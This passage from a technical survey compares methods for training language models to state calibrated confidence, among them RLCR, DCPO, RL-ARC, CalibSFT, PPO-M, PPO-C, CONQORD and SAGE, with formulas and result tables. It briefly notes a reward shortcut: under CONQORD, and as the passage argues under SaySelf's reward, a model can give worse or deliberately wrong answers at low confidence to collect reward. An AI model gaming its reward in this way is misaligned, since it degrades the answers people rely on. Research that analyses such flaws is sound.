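*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025; later at ICLR 2026) introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the best-known method of this kind. The model writes its reasoning, the answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1, each in its own tags. The longer of the two prompts asks the model to name specific weak points, ambiguities and alternative approaches in the analysis, but not to correct the answer.

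With $y$ for the correctness label and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

A separate format reward encourages the model to include all four parts in the right order. The table shows $R$ at several confidence levels, and the average $R$ at each level for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference | Average at p = 0.7 |
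|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with such honest confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most. Both parts follow from writing out the average:

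$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero at $c = p$, which leaves $p^2$, and this grows with $p$. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, an answer with an 80% chance earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the lowest average reward for a calibrated answer, whereas under SaySelf's reward it earns the maximum. Some proper scoring rules, such as the log score, don't guarantee that the answer more likely to be right earns more.

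The theorem describes the optimum, but training can be slow to approach it. Under RLCR, a right answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence $c$, while under RLVR the difference is always 1. If the model states a confidence of 0.1 on a hard problem, solving it raises the reward by only 0.2. RLCR therefore gives the model a weak incentive to improve on problems where it has learned to state low confidence.

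### Results on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been instruction-tuned. They used GRPO for one epoch, with 32 responses per question and without the usual KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The training set contained 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

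The mathematics training set has 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, all with numerical answers. The mathematics columns below give averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and held-out Big-Math problems. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right. The probe is a linear layer on the RLVR model's last hidden state.

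| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Math, accuracy | Math, ECE | Math, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 |
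| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE and Brier score are both 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% almost every time. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The RLCR model hadn't simply memorized its average accuracy in training, because all 1,000 test questions came with both of the needed paragraphs, while only a third of the training questions did.

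RLCR's stated confidence is still only moderately informative about individual answers. Its Brier score is 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 0.62 would score 0.235. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer probability ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). Fitting a calibration curve to that probability would probably have removed most of its calibration error on these questions, but Damani and colleagues did not include that baseline.

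On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's ECE and was much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but it needs a second large model both in training and in use. Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR's analyses of mathematics problems were generic and rarely referred to particular steps. To improve the analyses, they first fine-tuned the base model on 500 of its own solutions, each with an analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. RLCR then reached an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78, but this warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects.

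How much RLCR improves calibration depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR. For both models, accuracy under the two rewards differed by less than a point, and AUROC after RLCR was only 0.58.

Two other training schemes did worse than RLCR on HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from the finished RLVR model and used a Brier reward to train only the analysis and the confidence, leaving the answer tokens out of the loss, much as *Rewarding Doubt* does. Its ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC was 0.53. Damani and colleagues suggest that the RLVR model's outputs may have become too uniform for further reinforcement learning. The second gave a reward of 0.5 for declining to answer, and its ECE was 0.31. That reward only trains the model to judge whether its chance of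 being right is above or below one half.

### How much the written analysis adds

RLCR changes both the reward and the output format. To separate their effects, Damani and colleagues ran the RLCR and RLVR models trained on HotpotQA, each with and without the written analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
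| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 62.1% | 249 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.23 | 61.7% | 113 |
| RLVR | Yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 62.3% | 224 |
| RLVR | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 63.0% | 92 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's outputs were almost as short as the RLVR model's, and its ECE was a quarter as high. The analysis may matter even less than it appears to in the table, because the model was tested without one after always writing one in training. The experiment doesn't include a model trained with the RLCR reward but without the analysis.

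Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analyses contain useful information. They trained one set of classifiers on RLCR outputs, with the stated confidence removed, and another on RLVR outputs, which contain no analysis. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers trained on RLCR outputs were better calibrated. At 7 billion, the two sets did about equally well, so a large enough classifier can get the same information from the solution alone.

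When the RLCR model wrote several analyses of the same answer, its stated confidence usually changed little, and averaging the confidences improved the Brier score only modestly. Majority voting over sampled answers was more accurate with votes weighted by stated confidence than with votes counted equally.

### How GRPO can bias the confidence

A proper scoring rule can fail if the algorithm changes the rewards before using them. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this step can make a model severely overconfident when it predicts random yes-or-no outcomes, such as the result of an experiment. All outputs in a group state a probability for the same event, so their rewards all depend on the same outcome.

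Suppose the event happens 70% of the time, the reward is the negative squared error, and half of a group's outputs state 0.7 while the other half state 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for stating 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for stating 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
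| Advantage of 0.9, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training correctly lowers the probability of stating 0.9. The division turns +0.04 and −0.16 into +1 and −1, so the large penalty for an overconfident wrong answer counts no more than the small gain for a correct one. The more frequent outcome then determines the direction of the update, and the stated confidence rises toward 1. The log score also gives +0.40 in this example.

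Bereket and Leskovec derive the general form. For a prediction $c$ of an event with probability $p$, the average GRPO advantage is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(c,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(c,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0},$$

where $r(c,1)$ and $r(c,0)$ are the rewards if the event does or doesn't happen, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in each case. When most predictions are above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, which shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. As the predictions rise, the imbalance grows.

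The experiments used the log score. In the first, a minimal model chose among 99 probabilities for questions from 20 categories, each with its own true rate. Standard GRPO drove the model to the highest available probability for every category with a true rate above 0.5, and to the lowest for the others. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on cells. The outcomes came from a real experiment that used CRISPR interference to lower the expression of chosen genes.

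| Algorithm | Synthetic data, ECE | Synthetic data, AUROC | Gene experiment, ECE | Gene experiment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all three, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would miss the problem, which a one-line change fixes.

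The result only partly applies to RLCR. Each RLCR response has its own answer, so a group often contains both right and wrong answers, and the same divisor applies to both. The bias should return on questions where every response gives the same answer, because the whole group is then either right or wrong. Damani and colleagues left out the division for a different reason, to help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Some later methods, including Ma and colleagues' method, keep the division.

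### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy more on difficult mathematics than it had on HotpotQA. Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

1. The model samples eight responses to a question, each with its reasoning and answer first and a confidence at the end.
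2. GRPO computes one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the reasoning and answer tokens.
3. It computes a second advantage from calibration and applies it only to the confidence tokens.

Low confidence therefore no longer weakens the incentive to find the right answer. The calibration reward is $-|c - t|$, the negative absolute error between the confidence $c$ and the target $t$, so its effect depends on $t$.

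With each response's own correctness label as the target, this reward would amount to the improper linear score. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected error is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c = p + (1-2p)\,c.$$

This is linear in $c$, lowest at a confidence of 1 when $p$ is above 0.5 and at 0 when $p$ is below 0.5. The slope for a single response is −1 or +1 however far the confidence is from the label, so the more common outcome determines whether 0 or 1 is best, as in the GRPO example.

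Averaging correctness over the group of responses changes the target from 0 or 1 to a share such as 0.7. Minimizing absolute error then leads to the right confidence, as it does with Jenane and colleagues' entropy targets. Ma and colleagues describe the benefit as less noise, since the variance of the error's slope falls from $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response, to zero if the group share is exact. The more important change is that the confidence that minimizes expected error moves from 1 to 0.7 when $p = 0.7$. A share computed from eight responses is still noisy, with a standard error of 0.16 at that value of $p$.

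A group average gives right and wrong answers to a question the same target, so it can't teach the model to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues therefore mix the group's accuracy $a$ with the individual label:

$$t = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\,y, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

If 70% of a group's answers are right, the target confidence is 0.85 for the right ones and 0.35 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones minimizes absolute error by always stating 0.85, the more common target, which makes it overconfident. With squared error, it would do best by stating the average target, 0.7. The paper's theorem on optimal confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the absolute error used in training.

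The table averages five benchmarks (MATH-500 and two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions) for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, classifier on token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, individual labels only (λ = 0) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
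| DCPO, group accuracy only (λ = 1) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, and its lead in calibration is small. Its 8.8-point accuracy lead on AIME 2024 (41.6% against 32.8%) is imprecise because it comes from 30 problems with four attempts each. The MATH results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are stronger evidence, with accuracies of 36.5% for DCPO, 36.3% for GRPO and 28.8% for RLCR. On three programming benchmarks, DCPO also matched GRPO's average accuracy of about 51%, while RLCR averaged about 48%.

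Individual labels alone worked better than you would expect from the argument about absolute error, probably in part because the model almost always or almost never solves many mathematics problems, and a confidence near 1 or 0 is about right for those. Group accuracy alone did worst, mainly on the AIME problems, and the paper doesn't explain why it generalized so poorly to them.

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss of accuracy to a conflict between gradients. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more frequent also raises average confidence. They conclude that in an overconfident model, the steps that improve accuracy make calibration worse.

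The derivation leaves out that accuracy also rises. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 0.9 for right answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. Its average confidence of 0.85 is 0.35 too high. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, and the gap shrinks to 0.26. The conflict appears only if the calibration target stays at the old accuracy of 50%. A simpler explanation is that solving a problem at low confidence earns little reward. This fits the larger losses on hard problems and with a weak model, but neither paper tests it.

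DCPO's own ablation does support separate rewards. Without the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep a single reward but ask for two confidences, one in the answer ($c_a$) and one in the reasoning that led to it ($c_r$). They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

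When the answer is right, the model loses reward if its confidence in the answer differs much from its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it loses reward for any confidence in its reasoning. Only the final answer is checked for correctness, not the reasoning steps.

The penalty also makes the reward favor underconfidence. Suppose both weights equal $\lambda$ and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The best reasoning confidence is then $c_r = p\,c_a$, and the best answer confidence is

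$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 1$, that is 0.58. A smaller weight gives a smaller bias.

Lee and Lee trained three models on Big-Math and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six sets of questions from other domains. Each cell lists the results for RLVR, RLCR and RL-ARC, in that order.

| Model | Math, accuracy | Math, ECE | Other domains, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
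| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 54.8% / 56.5% | 0.40 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% / 66.0% / 66.1% | 0.32 / 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% / 52.1% / 56.7% | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR in every comparison, most clearly outside mathematics. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a reward that lowers confidence uniformly would reduce ECE there even if the second confidence carried no information. It would not raise AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Outside mathematics, AUROC was 0.54 for both methods with Qwen2.5 and 0.64 for both with the Llama model, and rose from 0.66 to 0.69 with Qwen3, so most of the gain there looks like a shift in the level of confidence. Within mathematics, Qwen3's AUROC rose from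 0.76 to 0.83, a real improvement in ranking, though a separately trained confidence estimator on the RLVR model also reached 0.83.

RL-ARC recovered some of the accuracy that RLCR lost. Its penalty may have contributed, because it widens the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer with the same confidence $c$ from $2c$ to $2c + \lambda c^2$.

### Models that rarely state a low confidence

Reinforcement learning depends on the confidences that a model samples, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured how narrow their range is at the start of training. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and their wrong answers also had high confidences.

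RLCR training on Qwen3-8B lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC, and the model kept choosing among a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may explain why Damani and colleagues got a much smaller improvement with Qwen3-8B than with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO formula in the priors paper divides by the standard deviation, which could also have kept confidences high.

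The paper gives a lower limit for the cost. If an answer is right with probability $p$, and the model states a confidence within $\delta$ of $p$ only a fraction $m$ of the time, then

$$\text{expected Brier loss} \ge p(1-p) + \delta^2(1-m).$$

A model that never states a confidence below 0.8 has an expected loss of at least 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46 on an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

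1. Sample 50 responses to each question and grade them.
2. Give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own label, the same mixture as in DCPO.
3. Draw equally many responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train on the confidence tokens of all responses, but on the reasoning and answer tokens of right responses only.

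With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ for the cross-entropy on the reasoning and answers of right responses and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}$ for that on all the confidences, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

The paper averages each term over its own tokens so that the long reasoning doesn't outweigh the few confidence tokens. It proves that the mixed targets preserve the optimum of any strictly proper scoring rule, because their average for a question is $p$. This guarantee applies only loosely to the actual training, because the loss is cross-entropy on text and step 3 changes the mix of responses. Neither difference matters much if the purpose is only to make low confidences available for reinforcement learning to select.

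In tests on 16 benchmarks, starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for all five methods, including RLCR, DCPO and *Rewarding Doubt*, with comparable accuracy. Anyone planning to use one of these methods can check for the problem by sampling a few hundred responses and counting how many state a confidence below 0.5.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

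When the evidence fits several answers, one answer with a confidence of 0.4 leaves out what the other possibilities are. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list of $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. In one medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

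where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is among the accepted ones. A format reward requires the answers to differ and, when only one can be right, the confidences to add up to at most 1.

This version avoids RLCR's weak incentive to answer correctly at low confidence, which matters because the later answers in a list are usually unlikely to be right. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one at the same confidence raises the reward by $1 + (2c_i - 1)/K$. With three answers, the increase is at least two thirds, even at a confidence of 0.

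Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: diagnosis from a short case description (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with one or both of the needed paragraphs missing, and short programming problems (MBPP). The table compares independent samples from an ordinary RLCR model with a single list from the new model.

| Task | Right answers per set | Tokens per set | First or single answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
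| DDXPlus | 0.65 → 0.77 | 1,378 → 510 | 55% → 43% |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 → 0.27 | 1,782 → 622 | 17% → 19% |
| MBPP | 0.89 → 1.38 | 518 → 251 | 27% → 48% |

The lists contained more right answers and used fewer than half the tokens, because the model reasoned once for the whole set. But on DDXPlus, its first answer was right less often than a single answer from ordinary RLCR, so the method suits a user who will consider the whole list. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for whole sets, measured by comparing the combined confidence with how often at least one answer is right. A set can be well calibrated even if its confidence is divided wrongly among the answers, so a user who relies on the individual numbers should check those separately.

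## Correcting preference training that favours confident answers

RLVR needs answers that a program can check. Chat training mostly relies on human preferences instead. People choose the better of two responses to a prompt $x$, and a reward model $R$ learns to give the chosen response $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_r$ by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr).$$

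PPO then trains the language model to write responses with high scores, minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model.

This loss doesn't depend on whether a stated confidence is justified. Suppose the reward model scores an answer 0.1 higher when it ends in "Confidence: 9" than when it ends in "Confidence: 2". At the optimum, the odds of writing 9 over 2 grow by a factor of exp(0.1/$\beta$), which is about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. DPO can have the same effect without a separate reward model, because the trained model's own probabilities define an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. (Preference collapse, described earlier, is a separate effect on the probabilities of the answers.)

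### Testing a reward model for confidence bias

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for this bias with RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then appended random numbers to the responses, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. They compared scores in four settings:

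1. the original pairs, with no confidence
2. the chosen response with low confidence against the rejected one with high confidence
3. the chosen response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence
4. the rejected response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence

They tested ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, and the implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B. In the first setting, both mostly scored the chosen response higher. In the second, high confidence on the rejected response often reversed the ranking. In the third and fourth, where only the number differed, both consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for rejected responses. The test shows that the bias exists but not what causes it. Preference datasets contain few stated confidences, so the models may be generalizing from people's preference for confident wording.

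### PPO-M and PPO-C

PPO-M corrects the reward model before PPO starts. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 pairs from each of twelve preference datasets and, where the datasets included ratings, kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality. They made two copies of each response, one with a random high confidence $h$ and one with a random low confidence $l$, and fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

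$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

PPO-M trains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence after a good response and below it after a bad one. If a response has a 70% chance of being the chosen one, the loss is lowest when high confidence scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more than low confidence. Training never compares 7 with 10 and never includes 4, 5 or 6, so any number from 7 to 10 is equally good under this loss. PPO-M can therefore remove a general preference for high numbers, but it does not make the calibrated number, here 7, score highest.

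PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. It removes the confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the response, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares that score with a running average $\bar r$ of past scores. After each batch, the average moves a tenth of the way toward the batch mean. The reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5) = \bar r + 2s(\hat r - \bar r).$$

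In the second form, confidence works like the size of a bet. Stating 0 earns the running average however bad the response is, and stating 1 doubles the response's distance from that average. Because the reward is linear in $s$, stating 1 is the best choice whenever the response's expected score is above the average by any margin, which is the same flaw as in the improper linear score. The reward also compares each response with an average score rather than a standard of correctness, so even if a model is right 90% of the time, the reward pushes its confidence toward 0 on every response that scores below average.

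Scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The preference loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss.

### Results for PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues started from versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They ran PPO for one epoch on 20,480 prompts. For the new methods, they added a request for the model's confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The six test datasets were GSM8K, SciQ, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, an object-counting task and four professional subjects from MMLU. The table gives averages over these datasets when the models answered without reasoning first.

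| Training | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC | Llama, accuracy | Mistral, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% | 0.40 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% | 0.41 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% | 0.33 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% | 0.35 |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward model's bias carries over to the language model. Llama's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 on GSM8K and object counting, the score of a model that always states the same confidence. The evidence against ordinary PPO is weaker than the paper suggests, since PPO lowered Llama's ECE on four of the six datasets in this setting, partly because accuracy rose.

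PPO-M and PPO-C lowered the average ECE for both models but did little to help confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Mistral's average AUROC was 0.52 after PPO-M, compared with 0.54 after ordinary PPO. Without reasoning, the models solved only 8% to 12% of GSM8K problems, and their ECE on that benchmark stayed at about 0.80 or above. When Llama was allowed to reason, its ECE on GSM8K was 0.155 after PPO-C (76.4% accuracy) and 0.257 after ordinary PPO (73.9% accuracy).

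PPO-M and PPO-C mostly preserved general chat ability. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, it scored 10.0 before PPO, 14.6 after ordinary PPO, 14.1 after PPO-M and 13.7 after PPO-C.

The DPO version, called CDPO, adds the same comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss with a weight $w$. With $r$ for the implicit reward, it minimizes

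$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\bigr) - w\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Both texts in each added term contain the same response, so its probability cancels and the term trains only the confidence. The first term still trains the responses. The added terms have the same weakness as PPO-M's loss because they compare high confidence with low confidence and never favor a particular number.

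Leng and colleagues applied CDPO, with $w = 0.5$, to a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO. With reasoning, the average ECE over the six datasets fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and the average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, a clearer gain in ranking than either PPO method achieved. However, ordinary DPO on the same pairs without the confidences reached an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.61, so more than half of the drop in ECE came from further preference training. The paper doesn't explain why this training lowered ECE. Arena-Hard scores rose from 13.4 to 15.9 with CDPO and to 14.3 with the additional ordinary DPO.

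### CONQORD

A few months earlier, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried a method similar to PPO-M in *When to Trust LLMs*. (They are a different team from the Tao and colleagues who trained hedged sentences.) They trained a reward model to give high scores to good responses with high confidence and to bad responses with low confidence. PPO with this reward lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7B, but also its accuracy. They suggest that the model learned a shortcut, which was to write worse responses with low confidence. SaySelf's reward permits the same shortcut. PPO-M probably avoids it because it starts from a reward model that already ranks responses by quality, and that ranking barely changed during the extra training.

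Their solution, CONQORD, separates the two goals. A reward model trained on ordinary preference data gives each response a quality score $Q_i$, and a second term compares the response and its confidence $c_i$ with the others in the batch:

$$R_i = Q_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i}(c_i - c_j)(Q_i - Q_j).$$

The sum is positive when better responses have higher confidence. Tao and colleagues describe it as preserving order, but it also rewards exaggerated confidence scores. With $n$ responses in the batch and an average quality of $\bar Q$, raising $c_i$ changes the sum at a rate of $n(Q_i - \bar Q)$, whatever the value of $c_i$. The sum is therefore largest when confidence is 1 for every response above the average and 0 for every response below it, almost exactly as in PPO-C.

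They tested the method on TruthfulQA, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Each cell shows the result for the original model and then for CONQORD.

| Model | ECE | Rank correlation with correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.633 → 0.186 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 23.9% → 23.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 42.1% → 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.338 → 0.023 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 32.4% → 32.9% |
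| Llama-2-13B | 0.589 → 0.494 | 0.06 → 0.18 | 30.5% → 30.1% |

A model that always stated a confidence of 0.33 would have an even lower ECE than Mistral's 0.023. A rank correlation of 0.15 means that confidence is only weakly related to whether an answer is right. Zephyr lost five points of accuracy, so separating the rewards did not fully preserve answer quality. For Llama-2-13B, a prompting method that combines reasoning with several samples had a lower ECE (0.370) without any training.

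### Judged quality and factual correctness

Bani-Harouni and colleagues object that CONQORD does not address factual calibration. The objection also applies to PPO-M and PPO-C, which prompt the model for its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of a response. For example, one RewardBench prompt is a question about how to detail a car. People can say which of two replies is better, but neither is simply right or wrong, so when the model states a confidence of 7, it's unclear what should be true 70% of the time.

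Even on factual questions, quality scores can rank wrong answers above correct ones. If a reward model scored answers only on thoroughness, and thorough answers were right no more often than short ones, confidence that followed the scores perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 against correctness, which is no better than chance. A chosen response can also be wrong and a rejected one right, because preference labels record only which response people preferred. Whether these methods improve factual calibration therefore depends on how well the reward model detects errors, and on a later correction that rescales the confidence values to match observed accuracy.

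### SAGE and GUPO

A preference over confidences can also come from the model's own samples, without human judgments. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) build a target from 20 responses to each question, using von Neumann entropy as Jenane and colleagues did. They point out that two responses ending in "A" and "B", or in 52 and 53, may have nearly the same embedding even though at most one is right.

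SAGE (semantic-answer guided entropy) therefore reduces the similarity of two responses when their final answers differ:

$$K_{ij} = K^{\text{text}}_{ij}\,\bigl(c + (1-c)\,e_{ij}\bigr), \qquad t = -\frac{1}{\log n}\,\text{tr}(P \log P), \quad P = \frac{K}{\text{tr}(K)}.$$

$K^{\text{text}}$ is the similarity of the embeddings, $n$ is the number of responses, and $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if not. Multiple-choice answers are equivalent if they have the same letter, numbers if they have the same value, algebraic answers if a symbolic check shows they are equal, and free-text answers if their names or meanings match. The main experiments use $c = 0.8$. The target $t$ is an uncertainty, so the corresponding confidence is $1-t$.

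The target runs from 0 to 1 but is not a probability of error. If the 20 responses are worded identically except that ten end in A and ten in B, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.11. A model trained to match this target would state 89% confidence, although at most half of the responses can be right. Differences in the wording of the reasoning raise the uncertainty but have no fixed relation to errors.

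The training method, group-uncertainty preference optimization (GUPO), starts with supervised fine-tuning on the output format. The model then writes several responses to a question, each with an answer $z_i$ and a stated uncertainty $v_i$ whose value is $u_i$. Each statement gets a weight according to its distance from the target:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\bigl(-(u_i - t)^2/T\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(-(u_j - t)^2/T\bigr)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(v_i \mid x, z_i).$$

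If the target is 0.3 and two responses state 0.3 and 0.9, their weights are 0.59 and 0.41 at $T = 1$, and 0.97 and 0.03 at $T = 0.1$. Unlike DPO, this method accounts for how far each stated value is from the target. The loss covers only the uncertainty, so it doesn't directly train the answers.

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct separately on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MATH-500 and TriviaQA. They report very low errors, including an ECE of 0.024 and a Brier score of 0.020 on MATH-500. These scores seem to measure distance from SAGE's own target rather than from correctness. In one run with $c = 0$, the model always stated an uncertainty of 0, so its ECE and Brier score against correctness labels would both equal its share of wrong answers, which was at least 0.35. The reported Brier score is 0.083, and the reported ECE is 0.178, which is close to the average target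 of 0.193.

Accuracy among the most confident answers doesn't have this problem. The table shows accuracy for the more confident half of the answers. The supervised baseline is the method of Jang and colleagues. The plain entropy is the same target with $c = 1$, so final answers have no special role.

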